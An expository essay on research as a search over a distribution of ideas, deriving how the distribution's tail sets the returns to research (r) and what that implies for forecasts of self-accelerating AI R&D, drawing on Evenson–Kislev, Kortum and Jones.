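# Research as a Search for Better Ideas: Distribution Tails and the Returns to AI Research

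## Research as repeated draws from a pool of ideas

Economists who study technological progress often describe research as a search through a large pool of ideas, such as chemical compounds, crop varieties or ways of training a neural network. A research team cannot tell how good an idea is until it tries it. Most ideas turn out no better than the method already in use, but occasionally one is better and the team switches to it. Since the 1970s, economists have used this model to explain why progress takes more and more effort to sustain. How quickly the returns to research diminish now also matters for forecasts of AI progress, because AI systems have begun to do part of the research that improves them.

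In the simplest case, a single team tests ideas one at a time and keeps the best one so far. A *draw* is one idea tried and evaluated. Its quality is random before the test and follows a probability distribution called the *search distribution*. The *frontier* (A) is the level of technology in use, which here is the quality of the best idea so far. *Cumulative research* (K) is the total number of draws to date. A new draw raises the frontier only if its quality exceeds the current level. The chance of that depends on the distribution's *upper tail*, which is the probability that a draw exceeds a high level x, as a function of x. If one idea in a hundred beats the current frontier, the next improvement takes a hundred draws on average. That average rises to ten thousand once the frontier reaches a level that only one idea in ten thousand beats.

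How often records occur does not depend on the shape of the distribution. Suppose the team has made fifty draws. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the fiftieth is a new record is one in fifty. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), which builds on this fact, shows that in general draw number i sets a record with probability 1/i. The expected number of records after K draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which is close to the natural logarithm of K plus 0.58. A hundred draws yield about five records, and ten thousand yield fewer than ten. The shape of the distribution does affect how much each record improves on the last.

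Some AI systems now do research in nearly this way. Yang and Cao (2026), in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, studied systems in which a language model proposes a change to a program, an automatic test scores the result, and the system keeps the best version. They gave each search method 500 evaluations on each of twelve optimisation tasks and plotted the highest score among the first n attempts, which is the frontier of the simple model. They count evaluations because a language model can produce candidates faster than anyone can check them. The simplest case assumes that every draw comes from the same fixed distribution, but in these systems the language model sees the results of earlier attempts before it proposes the next, so the draws are not independent. How the search was organised strongly affected how fast the frontier rose.

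### Sugarcane, and a puzzle about patents

The search model grew out of a study of plant breeding. In *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, Evenson and Kislev (1976) examined the history of sugarcane, where breeders cross plants, raise thousands of seedlings with random combinations of genes, and propagate the few that look superior. A research station in Barbados ran a programme of random crossings from 1880 to 1939. It released ten important commercial varieties between 1902 and 1912, one between 1914 and 1928, and one more (with three minor ones) between 1928 and 1939. In its last decade, the programme needed about 13,000 seedlings for each success. In 1929 the station started a second programme, in which breeders chose parent plants for the traits they wanted. Its first five successes took about 1,800 seedlings each, and the next nine about 2,700 each.

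These counts are small and come from one station, so they illustrate the model more than they test it. Still, both of the model's main features appear in the counts. Search within one pool gets harder as it goes on, and moving to a better pool makes it easier again.

In Evenson and Kislev's mathematical model, researchers run n trials in each period, and farmers adopt the best resulting variety only if it beats the yield in use. If F(x) is the probability that a single draw is at or below x, the best of n independent draws is at or below x with probability F(x) to the power n. One case they work through is the exponential distribution, whose tail shrinks by the same factor for every extra unit of yield. The expected best of n draws then equals the lowest possible yield plus a constant times (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), so the tenth trial adds a tenth as much as the first.

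As the yield in use rises, the expected gain from another trial falls, and research stops when even a single trial would cost more than it is expected to return. Evenson and Kislev call such a technology exhausted. They stress that exhaustion is an economic condition, because good varieties may remain in the pool and the search resumes if trials become cheap enough.

In their model, lasting progress has to come from basic research, which can raise the average of the search distribution, widen its spread, or open up a new distribution. They cite the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, whose collection of 15,000 rice varieties greatly widened the range from which breeders could draw. They also prove that if basic research raises the average at a constant rate and the number of trials per period stays constant, the technology in use eventually improves at the same rate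 as basic knowledge. Extra trials bring practice closer to what basic knowledge allows, but they do not change the long-run rate of improvement. Evenson and Kislev (2005) later applied the model to the modern crop varieties of the Green Revolution.

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) applies the model from crop breeding to the whole economy. It sets out to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. Several leading growth models of the early 1990s made productivity growth proportional to the number of researchers, so growth should have risen about sixfold too. The flat patent numbers are easy to explain if a patent is a record, because each doubling of cumulative research produces roughly the same number of new records. Research therefore has to keep doubling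 to hold the flow of patents steady. To get steady productivity growth as well, Kortum had to assume that the search distribution has a Pareto upper tail, which falls as a power of x.

### The standard research equation

Several recent models of AI progress leave individual draws out. They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, which relates the growth of technology directly to research effort:

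growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

R is current research effort, such as the number of researchers or the number of draws they make per year. The right-hand side usually includes a constant multiplier, which equals one in suitable units. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is below one, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.5, for example, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If β = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that a given research staff can achieve.

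Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, solve the equation in a few lines. The growth rate of A is (dA/dt)/A. Multiplying both sides by A^β gives

A^(β−1) × dA/dt = R^λ

The left-hand side is the rate of change of A^β/β. Adding up both sides over time therefore gives

A^β = (starting value of A)^β + β × (R^λ accumulated over time)

Once the frontier is far beyond its starting point, the first term on the right hardly matters. If λ = 1, accumulated R equals K, so A^β is proportional to K, and A is proportional to K^(1/β). One per cent more cumulative research then raises the frontier by 1/β per cent at every level of K.

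If λ is below one, the same reasoning works for research that grows steadily. Suppose R grows at 10 per cent a year. K ends up growing at 10 per cent too, accumulated R^λ grows at λ times 10 per cent, and A grows at λ/β times 10 per cent. The *returns parameter* (r) is the percentage rise in the frontier for each one per cent rise in cumulative research, and in the standard equation

r = λ/β

This also lets economists roughly estimate r, without knowing λ or β separately, by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. If a field's research effort grows at 10 per cent a year and its technology at 5 per cent, r is about one half.

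### Why r matters for AI

For most technologies, a planner can use r to work out how fast the research budget has to grow. A low value makes progress expensive, but there is no particular value at which progress changes sharply unless the technology can do the research itself.

AI researchers often measure progress in their field by *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an example: between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of computer chips stays fixed. If better software halves the computing power that one AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them.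 Research effort R is then proportional to A. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets up the problem in this way, and so does the simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

The consequences are easiest to follow with λ = 1. Cumulative research grows by R each year, R is proportional to A, and A is proportional to K^r. So

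dK/dt is proportional to K^r

Each doubling of K takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it, so successive doublings take less time if r is above one and more time if r is below one. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 2^(1−r) years.

- At r = 0.8 each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last, and after ten of them the next one takes four years. Progress continues, but ever more slowly.
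- At r = 1 every doubling takes a year. Growth is exponential.
- At r = 1.2 each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the last. The times form a shrinking geometric series whose sum is finite, so infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. In the equation, K and A reach infinity at a definite date.

The threshold is the same when λ is below one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, puts AI labour into the standard equation and finds that dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). This diverges in finite time if the exponent exceeds one, which happens exactly when λ is larger than β, that is, when r exceeds one. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, which is a different number from λ/β.)

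The claim worth arguing about is that progress could follow the accelerating curve for a while, perhaps through many doublings. This doesn't require progress to become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field thinks it would, since some limit on A or some factor outside the equation would take over before the critical date.

Even that claim rests on strong assumptions about the loop. A draw is an idea that has been tried and evaluated, and in AI research evaluation usually means running an experiment on the same fixed stock of chips. A thousand times as many AI researchers will not make a thousand times as many draws if they have to queue for experiments. Epoch AI warns that the simple model overstates the case for runaway growth if software progress does little to reduce the computing power that experiments need. It also notes that some of the available data measure efficiency in training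 AI systems, whereas the loop depends on efficiency in running them. On the other hand, Ord notes that the model counts only additional AI researchers of the same ability, while real systems could also become more able.

Despite these reservations, r has become the central number in the debate. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) treat r = 1 as the dividing line between progress that fades and progress that speeds up. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They consider the question somewhat urgent, citing Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Starting from recent estimates that put r above one, they calculate that the pace of AI progress would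 increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, provided that no other bottleneck appears and r stays the same.

The second condition is easy to overlook because the standard equation assumes it. λ and β are fixed numbers, so their ratio, r, is fixed too, and an estimate of r from past data still applies in a future where the frontier may be thousands of times higher. Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that r is constant, and they note that progress that is accelerating today need not keep accelerating. Ord shows that the outcome can depend heavily on the exact form of the equation. If dA/dt equals A × log A instead of a power of A, A eventually grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date.

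The search model lets us calculate r, which depends on how much further the frontier moves when the team makes one per cent more draws. That in turn depends on how quickly the upper tail thins out as the frontier advances. In Evenson and Kislev's exponential case, the percentage gain shrinks as draws accumulate, so r falls even though the pool and the researchers stay the same. Forecasts of self-accelerating AI progress can therefore treat r as a constant only if the ideas available to AI research have a tail that keeps it constant.

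## How the tail of the distribution sets the returns to research

To calculate r from a search distribution, we need to know how far the best idea typically moves when a team makes more draws. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proved a theorem that answers this for any continuous distribution. Let T(x) be the upper tail, the probability that a draw exceeds quality x, and let A be the best of K independent draws. T(A), the probability that the next draw beats the frontier, shrinks as the search goes on, so Jones multiplies it by K to offset this. As K grows, the distribution of K × T(A) approaches the exponential distribution with mean one.

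That exponential distribution describes the luck of the search, and it appears whether the quality of ideas follows an exponential, normal or any other continuous distribution.

### Proof of the theorem

The proof takes five steps.

1. The best of K draws is at or below x only if every draw is. A single draw is at or below x with probability 1 − T(x), and the draws are independent, so A is at or below x with probability (1 − T(x))^K.
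2. Choose any number m between 0 and K. K × T(A) is at least m exactly when T(A) is at least m/K.
3. T falls as quality rises. So T(A) is at least m/K exactly when A is no higher than the quality level at which T equals m/K. Because T is continuous, there is such a level.
4. Put that level into the formula from step 1. The probability that K × T(A) is at least m equals (1 − m/K)^K.
5. As K grows, (1 − m/K)^K approaches e^(−m), which is the probability that an exponential variable with mean one is at least m.

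Step 4 replaces T(x) with the number m/K, so the result no longer depends on the shape of the distribution. The limit is a good approximation even after only a few draws. For m = 1, the formula gives 0.349 after ten draws and 0.3677 after a thousand, compared with a limit of 0.3679.

Describing each idea by its rank in the pool, T, instead of its quality makes it easier to see why the shape drops out. Only 1 per cent of the pool would beat an idea with T = 0.01. A random draw is equally likely to land in any 1 per cent of the pool, so the ranks of K draws are K numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The best idea has the smallest rank, which averages 1/(K + 1). This is also the probability that the next draw, number K + 1, sets a record, which agrees with the rule that draw number i sets a record with probability 1/i.

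Jones compares this to the chance that today's temperature is a record high. The theorem also shows how much that chance varies between teams, depending on what each has already found. After 1,000 draws, the chance that the next draw sets a record averages about one in 1,000, but in nine searches out of ten it lies between one in 20,000 and three in 1,000. The chance is lower for a team that made a lucky find early on.

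The proof does not require quality to be unbounded, so the pool may have a best possible idea. Jones also gives a version, suggested by Kortum, that does not need K to be large. In this version, the number of draws follows a Poisson distribution with mean K. The number of draws above x is then also Poisson, with mean K × T(x), so the chance that there are none is e^(−K × T(x)). This gives the exponential law, apart from a small correction for the case in which the team makes no draws.

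Independence is a stronger assumption, because researchers often try several similar ideas in a row. *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics* (Pruszczyk and Schehr, 2026) shows how to handle draws that are correlated only with their near neighbours in the sequence. The method divides the sequence into blocks about as long as the correlation lasts and keeps the best draw from each block. These best draws are nearly independent. With blocks of ten, K draws yield K/10 of them, and one per cent more draws still yields one per cent more. Mild correlation of this kind therefore slows the search by a constant factor but leaves r much the same.

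### From the theorem to r

Write the theorem as K × T(A) = ε, where ε stands for the luck of the search and averages one. Setting ε to exactly one gives the typical frontier:

T(A) = 1/K

After a thousand draws, the frontier is typically the quality that one idea in a thousand exceeds. Pruszczyk and Schehr use the same rule to estimate the size of a maximum and report that it also works for many systems with strongly correlated draws.

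Now hold luck fixed and raise K by one per cent. For the product to stay the same, T(A) has to fall by one per cent. The *local tail elasticity* (η) is the percentage fall in the tail probability when the quality level rises by one per cent. To make the tail probability fall by one per cent, the frontier therefore has to rise by 1/η per cent. That rise is r by definition, so

r = 1/η, evaluated at the frontier

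This formula follows from the theorem. The step from η to 1/η uses a lemma in Jones's appendix that the elasticity of an inverse function is one divided by the elasticity of the original. Suppose that raising the bar by 1 per cent would rule out 4 per cent of the ideas that beat the current frontier. Then η is 4 and r is 0.25.

The formula describes how the typical frontier moves. It applies to the median frontier or to the level that only the luckiest tenth of searches reach, provided η refers to that level. In an actual search, the frontier moves in jumps, with long waits between them.

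On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, η is the steepness of the tail. With a fixed pool, r is the same at every level if and only if η is constant, which makes the tail a straight line on this graph. A straight line with slope −θ is the function x^(−θ) times a constant, which is the *Pareto tail* with *tail index* θ.

The formula also connects search to the standard research equation. The frontier grows at r times the growth rate of K. If the team makes R draws a year, K grows at rate R/K, and R/K is about R × T(A). So

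growth rate of A = R × T(A)/η(A)

For a Pareto tail, the right-hand side is R × A^(−θ)/θ. This is the standard equation with λ = 1 and β = θ, apart from a constant multiplier. For an exponential tail, it is R × e^(−A)/A, which no fixed value of β can reproduce. An economist who fits the standard equation to a field whose ideas have an exponential tail would find a higher β in data from later periods.

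### Returns under eight distributions

For any given tail, we solve T(A) = 1/K for the frontier and then calculate η at that level. For the exponential distribution, T(x) = e^(−x), so the frontier is ln K. Its tail elasticity at x is x, because a one per cent rise in x adds x/100 to x, which lowers e^(−x) by about x per cent. At the frontier, η is therefore ln K and r is 1/ln K.

The table gives results for eight distributions, from heaviest tail to lightest. Each distribution is in its standard form, and the normal distribution and the logarithm of the lognormal variable have a standard deviation of one. In the Weibull row, s is the shape parameter, which equals 2 in the last two columns.

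| Search distribution | Tail probability T(x) | Typical frontier after K draws | r | r at 1,000 draws | r at 1,000,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-Pareto | 1/ln x | e^K | K | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Pareto | x^(−θ) | K^(1/θ) | 1/θ | 1 if θ = 1; 0.5 if θ = 2 | 1 if θ = 1; 0.5 if θ = 2 |
| Lognormal | normal tail at ln x | about e^√(2 ln K) | about 1/√(2 ln K) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exponential | e^(−x) | ln K | 1/ln K | 0.145 | 0.072 |
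| Normal | about e^(−x²/2)/(2.5x) | about √(2 ln K) | about 1/(2 ln K) | 0.096 | 0.043 |
| Weibull | e^(−x^s) | (ln K)^(1/s) | 1/(s ln K) | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| Gompertz | e^(1 − e^x) | ln(1 + ln K) | 1/[(1 + ln K) × ln(1 + ln K)] | 0.061 | 0.025 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 − x | 1 − 1/K | 1/(K − 1) | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

Most of the frontier formulas appear in a similar table by Jones, who leaves out constant multipliers. His lognormal row is e^√(ln K), without the factor of 2, but that factor is needed because inside an exponential it changes how fast the frontier grows. For the normal and lognormal distributions, the last two columns are calculated from the exact tail because the approximate formulas are inaccurate at these sizes. For the normal distribution at 1,000 draws, they give an r of 0.072 instead of 0.096. Pruszczyk and Schehr warn that the corrections to such approximations are particularly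 large in the normal case.

The lognormal has a *thin tail* in the sense that matters for r, because its tail falls faster than any power of x, and its r eventually approaches zero. It is easy to misclassify because statisticians often call it heavy-tailed, as *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) does, on the grounds that its tail falls more slowly than an exponential.

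The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, is at the other extreme among the unbounded distributions. Its frontier grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of draws. Going from a thousand draws to a million raises it by less than a third.

The uniform distribution represents pools with a hard ceiling. Under this distribution, each doubling of K halves the remaining gap to the ceiling, and r is almost inversely proportional to K. The gap shrinks more slowly if ideas become scarcer near the ceiling. For example, if the chance of landing within a small distance d of the ceiling is d³, the typical gap is 10 per cent after a thousand draws and still 1 per cent after a million.

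### From a thousand draws to a million

Suppose a team increases its total number of draws from 1,000 to 1,000,000 in three tenfold steps. If the value of ideas follows a Pareto distribution with θ = 1, each step multiplies the value of the best idea by 10. With θ = 2, each step multiplies it by about 3.16, the square root of 10. The third step brings the same percentage gain as the first, although it takes 100 times as many new draws.

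If idea quality is lognormal, each tenfold increase in draws raises the frontier by a smaller factor. The typical frontier is 22 times the median idea after 1,000 draws, and the next three tenfold increases raise it to 41, 71 and 116, multiplying it by about 1.9, 1.7 and 1.6. The proportional gains are smaller if idea quality is exponential. Over the same range, the frontier rises from 6.9 to 9.2, 11.5 and 13.8, so a thousandfold increase in draws only doubles it, and r falls by half, from 0.145 to 0.072.

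Between the thousandth draw and the millionth, a team can expect about seven records, whatever the distribution. If quality is exponential, each record adds one unit on average, however high the frontier already is. The frontier is about seven after a thousand draws, so seven more records roughly double it. If quality is Pareto, each record multiplies the frontier by a factor that has the same distribution at every level. The factor's geometric mean is 2.7 for θ = 1 and 1.6 for θ = 2, so seven records multiply the frontier by about a thousand in the first case and about thirty in the second.

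Luck matters much more when the tail is heavier. After 1,000 draws from the Pareto distribution with θ = 1, the best idea lies between 330 and 19,500 in nine searches out of ten. For the exponential distribution, the corresponding range is 5.8 to 9.9. A single technology's history may therefore be weak evidence about r if its ideas are Pareto. In his growth model, Jones removes the luck by averaging over a very large number of products, each with its own search.

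A slowly falling r can also be hard to tell from a constant one. The r reached at a thousand draws halves by a million draws if idea quality is exponentially distributed, but only by about 45 billion if it is lognormal. Over a tenfold or hundredfold increase in draws, a lognormal search could easily be mistaken for a Pareto one, whose r is constant. A search with a thin tail can still have a high r. If the logarithm of quality has a standard deviation of 4 instead of 1, r is four times as high at every K. It is 1.19 after 1,000 draws, drops below 1 at about 12,000, and reaches 0.81 at a million. An estimate from early in such a search would put r above the threshold of 1, where research accelerates, and a later estimate would put it below.

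### Why the answer depends on the unit of quality

Suppose one team measures the quality of ideas by x and another uses ln x. If ln x has an exponential distribution, the chance that it exceeds y is e^(−θy) for some constant θ. This is also the chance that x exceeds e^y, and it equals (e^y)^(−θ), so x has a Pareto tail with index θ. Jones notes this equivalence in his discussion of thicker tails. The two teams test the same ideas in the same order and agree about which is best, but the first finds constant returns to research, r = 1/θ, while the second finds that r falls as 1/ln K.

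Both teams are right. Jones's theorem concerns ranks, and any increasing change of unit preserves ranks, so both teams see the same number of records and the same odds of beating the frontier. Percentage gains in quality, however, can depend on the unit. Multiplying every quality by a constant doesn't change r, so a breeder gets the same r whether the harvest is weighed in kilograms or pounds. But squaring quality doubles r, so an astronomer who measures telescopes by mirror area will find twice the returns of one who measures them by diameter.

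The value of r also depends on where the yield scale starts. In Evenson and Kislev's exponential case, the frontier is the lowest possible yield plus a constant times roughly ln K. If the lowest yield is ten times that constant, r at 1,000 draws is 0.059. If yield is measured from the minimum instead, the same field trials give an r of 0.145.

This is a practical problem in AI, where progress has no single natural unit. One option is algorithmic efficiency, which has a true zero and for which a doubling means the same thing at every level. Another is the score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so progress measured in points on any one benchmark has to stop, however quickly the underlying systems improve.

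*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale without this limit. It assigns a capability number to each of 179 AI models and a difficulty number to each of 38 benchmarks, so that a model's score depends on the gap between the two. The score follows an S-shaped curve, which is at 50 per cent when capability equals difficulty and flattens out towards 0 and 100 per cent. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

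But the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The scores fit equally well if every capability and difficulty moves up or down by the same amount, so the researchers gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of zero. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and its GPT-5 has 2.65, a rise of 66 per cent. If the zero were ten units lower, the same rise would be 9 per cent, so a returns parameter based on percentage changes in capability would be meaningless.

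Differences between capability numbers are informative. Ho and colleagues compared models' capability numbers with their *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete at a given success rate. The fitted time horizon is proportional to e^(3.69 × capability), so an increase of 0.55 units in capability multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6. Capability accounts for about 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

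The fitted curves can be used to express the same research record in three different units. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold rise in cumulative AI research adds 0.55 units of capability. The time horizon then grows 7.6-fold with each step, so r is constant at 0.88. In capability units, each step adds the same amount to a larger total, so r falls. On a benchmark that starts at 50 per cent and has a fairly steep curve (a slope of 4 in the fitted equation), the scores after successive steps would be about 90, 98.8 and 99.9 per cent, and r drops almost to zero. A reader who saw only the benchmark scores might conclude that research had almost stopped producing gains.

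A forecast of self-accelerating progress has to measure A by how much more research AI systems do on the same chips, because the threshold at r = 1 applies when research effort is proportional to A. Efficiency in running AI researchers is such a measure. The time horizon would qualify only if a system that can handle tasks twice as long also did twice as much research, and there is no general reason to expect that. Statements such as "AI research has diminishing returns" or "AI ideas have a thin tail" are therefore incomplete without a unit.

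### The three classical limits

Statisticians studied the largest of many draws long before economists applied the idea to research. Under the central limit theorem, the average of many draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, usually approaches a normal distribution. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is the analogous result for the maximum. If the distribution of the shifted and rescaled maximum converges, the limit must be one of three types. *Extremes and regular variation* (Bingham and Ostaszewski, 2020), a survey of the field, gives the conditions under which each type appears.

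The *Fréchet* type arises if the tail is a power of x, possibly multiplied by a factor such as ln x that changes more slowly than any power. Bingham and Ostaszewski also give a simple sufficient condition, due to the mathematician Richard von Mises. The limit is Fréchet if x times the *hazard rate* approaches a positive constant, where the hazard rate is the probability density at x divided by the tail probability at x. This product is η, so under von Mises's condition r also approaches a positive constant. It may vary before then, since only an exact Pareto tail has a constant r from the start.

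The *Gumbel* type covers the exponential, normal, lognormal and Gompertz distributions. When quality has no upper limit, a tail of this type falls faster than any power, η grows without bound and r goes to zero. How fast r falls varies within the type. At a million draws, r is 0.20 for the lognormal and 0.025 for the Gompertz. For a forecast over a limited range of draws, that difference can matter more than the eventual limit.

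The last type, usually called *Weibull*, applies to pools with a hard ceiling in which the tail shrinks as a power of the distance to the ceiling. The Weibull distribution in the table, however, has no ceiling and belongs to the Gumbel class. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) points out this clash of names and proves that taking logarithms moves any variable from the Fréchet class to the Gumbel class. This extends the Pareto-to-exponential case to all power-like tails.

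The class, like r, depends on the unit of measurement. If AI capability had an exponential tail on the scale of Ho and colleagues, it would be in the Gumbel class. The same capability would be in the Fréchet class when measured by time horizon, and in the Weibull class when measured by scores on any single benchmark.

Some distributions fall outside the scheme. The main example is the log-Pareto, whose logarithm is Pareto, just as the logarithm of a lognormal variable is normal. Jones's theorem still covers these distributions as long as they are continuous, because he applies the tail function to the maximum instead of shifting and rescaling it. *On discrimination between classes of distribution tails* (2022) classes tails heavier than those of the Fréchet type as super-heavy and notes that they have no classical limit. There is a limit if statisticians also raise the maximum to a power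 that changes with K. *Extreme Limit Theory of Competing Risks under Power Normalization* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists the six possible limit types under this method. The log-Pareto fits the type in which ln x, rather than x, follows the Fréchet law.

Jones used the log-Pareto to show that search from a fixed distribution can produce the growth in Paul Romer's 1990 model, in which a constant number of researchers produces a constant percentage growth rate forever. These researchers make the same number of draws each year, so K grows linearly, and the frontier can grow exponentially only if its logarithm rises in proportion to K. With T(x) = 1/ln x, the typical frontier is e^K, which meets this condition. Kortum had concluded that no fixed search distribution could produce Romer's result, but he had considered only distributions with a classical limit.

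In the log-Pareto case, r is 1,000 after 1,000 draws, so ten more draws multiply the typical frontier by about 22,000. Each doubling of K squares the frontier. Chance shocks to the growth rate come from a distribution with a tail so heavy that it has no finite average, and productivity would differ between firms far more than economists observe. Jones therefore uses the case to illustrate his method and does not regard it as a realistic account of growth.

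## Why Kortum's model needs a Pareto tail, and how combinations can replace it

Growth in the log-Pareto case rises with the number of researchers, contrary to the American record that Kortum set out to explain. In that record, research employment rose sixfold, or about 4.6 per cent a year. Kortum's 1994 working paper gives evidence that the puzzle was not confined to one country or industry. Between 1952 and 1990, the number of patents granted to domestic residents had no trend in France, Germany, Britain or the United States. Of the countries compared, only Japan had a marked rise. Patents per unit of research spending fell in every American manufacturing industry with usable data, so the decline did not come from research moving into industries that rarely patent.

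Kortum's model leaves out the possibility that inventors had become less inclined to patent what they found. He had earlier concluded that this must be part of the explanation, but surveys of research managers did not support it. In the model, research remains worthwhile even as records become rarer, because a patent earns more in a larger economy.

### Patents as records across many goods

The economy in Kortum's model makes a large, fixed number of goods, and each good has its own frontier. Ideas come to researchers at random times, at an average rate of one per researcher per year in suitable units. Each idea applies to a random good and has a random quality. If it beats every earlier idea for that good, the researcher patents it and the better version replaces the old one. Researchers cannot aim at a particular good, which Kortum acknowledges is a strong assumption. With so many goods,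 luck averages out across the economy.

To count the patents, suppose there are G goods and R researchers. A typical good has received K/G draws so far, so the next draw for it sets a record with a probability of about G/K. With R draws a year,

patents per year = R × G/K = G × (growth rate of K)

because R/K is the growth rate of cumulative research. If research employment grows at 4.6 per cent a year, K eventually does too. Each good then gets a new patent about once every 22 years, whether the country has a thousand researchers or a million, and patents per researcher fall at the rate at which research grows. This part of the argument works for any continuous search distribution.

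### From steady patents to a Pareto tail

For productivity to grow steadily with a constant flow of patents, each patent must also bring the same percentage improvement on average, however advanced the technology already is. Kortum calls the ratio of new quality to old the inventive step, and he requires its distribution to be the same at every frontier.

Let T(x) again be the upper tail, and set the lowest possible quality at 1, so that T(1) = 1. Among the draws that beat a frontier x, the share that beat it by at least a factor y is T(xy)/T(x). This share must not depend on x, so it must equal its value at x = 1, which is T(y). Therefore

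T(xy) = T(x) × T(y)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Raising quality by a factor x and then by a factor y lowers ln T by the sum of the two separate falls, so ln T must be a straight line when plotted against ln x. A line with slope −θ gives the Pareto tail, x^(−θ).

Under a Pareto distribution with θ = 2, a quarter of all patents at least double the quality of the good, wherever the frontier is. Under an exponential distribution, about one patent in 1,100 does so when the frontier is at 7, and about one in 1.2 million when it is at 14.

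The logarithm of a Pareto inventive step averages 1/θ. Multiplying this by the number of patents per good gives

growth rate of A = (growth rate of K)/θ

where A is now the geometric mean of quality across all goods. This agrees with the rule that r equals 1/η at the frontier.

Kortum's model fits the trends better than the magnitudes. Statistical studies of productivity and the stock of past research generally estimate r at below 0.1, which would make θ more than 10. With θ that high, Kortum can match the share of the American workforce in research, but industrial research then explains only 10 to 20 per cent of productivity growth. If he instead chooses θ to match the growth of productivity and research employment, the model predicts too many people in research.

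Population growth keeps this process going. More people buy more of each good, so a patent earns more, which pays for the longer search. If the population and its skills stopped growing, eventually nobody would choose to do research and productivity would stop growing. In the published 1997 article, Kortum also attributes the growth of research employment to population growth, and calculates that research earns society a return of more than 20 per cent.

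### What spillovers add

Kortum left spillovers out of the 1994 model to keep it simple, but suggested that research successes might create general knowledge that improves the search distributions. In the 1997 article, Kortum lets knowledge from past research shift the distributions that researchers sample. Adhami, who uses the same device in a model of firms, describes the shift as first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the chance of exceeding any given quality level never falls.

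The effect on r is easy to work out if the improvement follows a power of K. Suppose that, for a single good, the chance that a draw exceeds a high level x is K^γ × x^(−θ) once researchers have made K draws. The exponent γ measures the strength of the spillover and is zero if there is none. The expected number of draws above x is the sum of these chances over all draws so far, which is about K^(1+γ) × x^(−θ)/(1+γ). The typical frontier is the level at which this number equals one, so A is proportional to K^((1+γ)/θ) and

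r = (1 + γ)/θ

The chance that the latest draw is a record becomes (1 + γ)/K, so steady growth in K still produces a constant flow of patents. An r of one half could come from θ = 2 without spillovers or from θ = 4 with γ = 1, and both cases would produce similar trends in patents and productivity. A constant r estimated from such trends therefore does not directly measure the tail.

*Innovation as a search process*, a textbook treatment of the model, has a much stronger spillover. It first shows that growth slows toward zero if a constant number of researchers draw from the same Pareto distribution. It then lets the lowest possible quality of a draw rise in step with the frontier. Each draw then always has the same chance of success, so a constant number of researchers produces constant growth. But for the same reason, six times as many researchers would produce six times as many patents,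 so the original puzzle returns. To fit the data, spillovers have to be weak enough for patents per researcher to fall as research expands.

### An r above one and infinite averages

With one good and no spillovers, r = 1/θ exceeds one only if θ is below one. A Pareto distribution with θ below one has an infinite mean. When the lowest quality is 1, the mean is 1 plus the area under the tail x^(−θ) from 1 to infinity, and this area is infinite whenever θ is one or less.

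If a team drew from such a pool, the average quality of its ideas would never settle, because each new best idea would push it up again. At θ = 0.5, where r is 2, the qualities of all the draws sum on average to only about twice the best one, even after a million draws. At r = 1.2, the sum is about six times the best one after a very long search.

Economists who work with Pareto ideas usually assume this case away. Kortum's 1994 model assumes a θ above one, and so does *Innovation as a search process*, where the average improvement from a successful draw is 1/(θ − 1) and becomes infinite as θ falls to one. *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Jones 2004) imposes a similar restriction. In that model, an idea is a technique with two random numbers, one for the productivity of labour and one for the productivity of capital. If both numbers are Pareto, the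 best techniques together form the Cobb–Douglas production function, in which labour and capital each earn a fixed share of output. In the long run, technical change raises only the productivity of labour. Jones requires the two tail indices to sum to more than one so that expected output is finite. Expected output rises as cumulative research to the power of one over that sum, so the condition also keeps r below one.

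These restrictions make the models well behaved, but they are not evidence about the true value of r. The infinite mean doesn't prove that r must be below one either. A real pool presumably has a best idea, but its tail could follow a power law with θ below one over a long range before it bends towards that limit. Throughout that range r would be above one, although the mean of the whole pool would be finite. Spillovers can also raise r above one (θ = 2 and γ = 1.4 give r = 1.2), as can a technology with many components that researchers improve separately. But if search from a single fixed pool is the whole explanation, a forecaster who puts r above one is assuming that a few ideas account for a large part of the value of everything tried.

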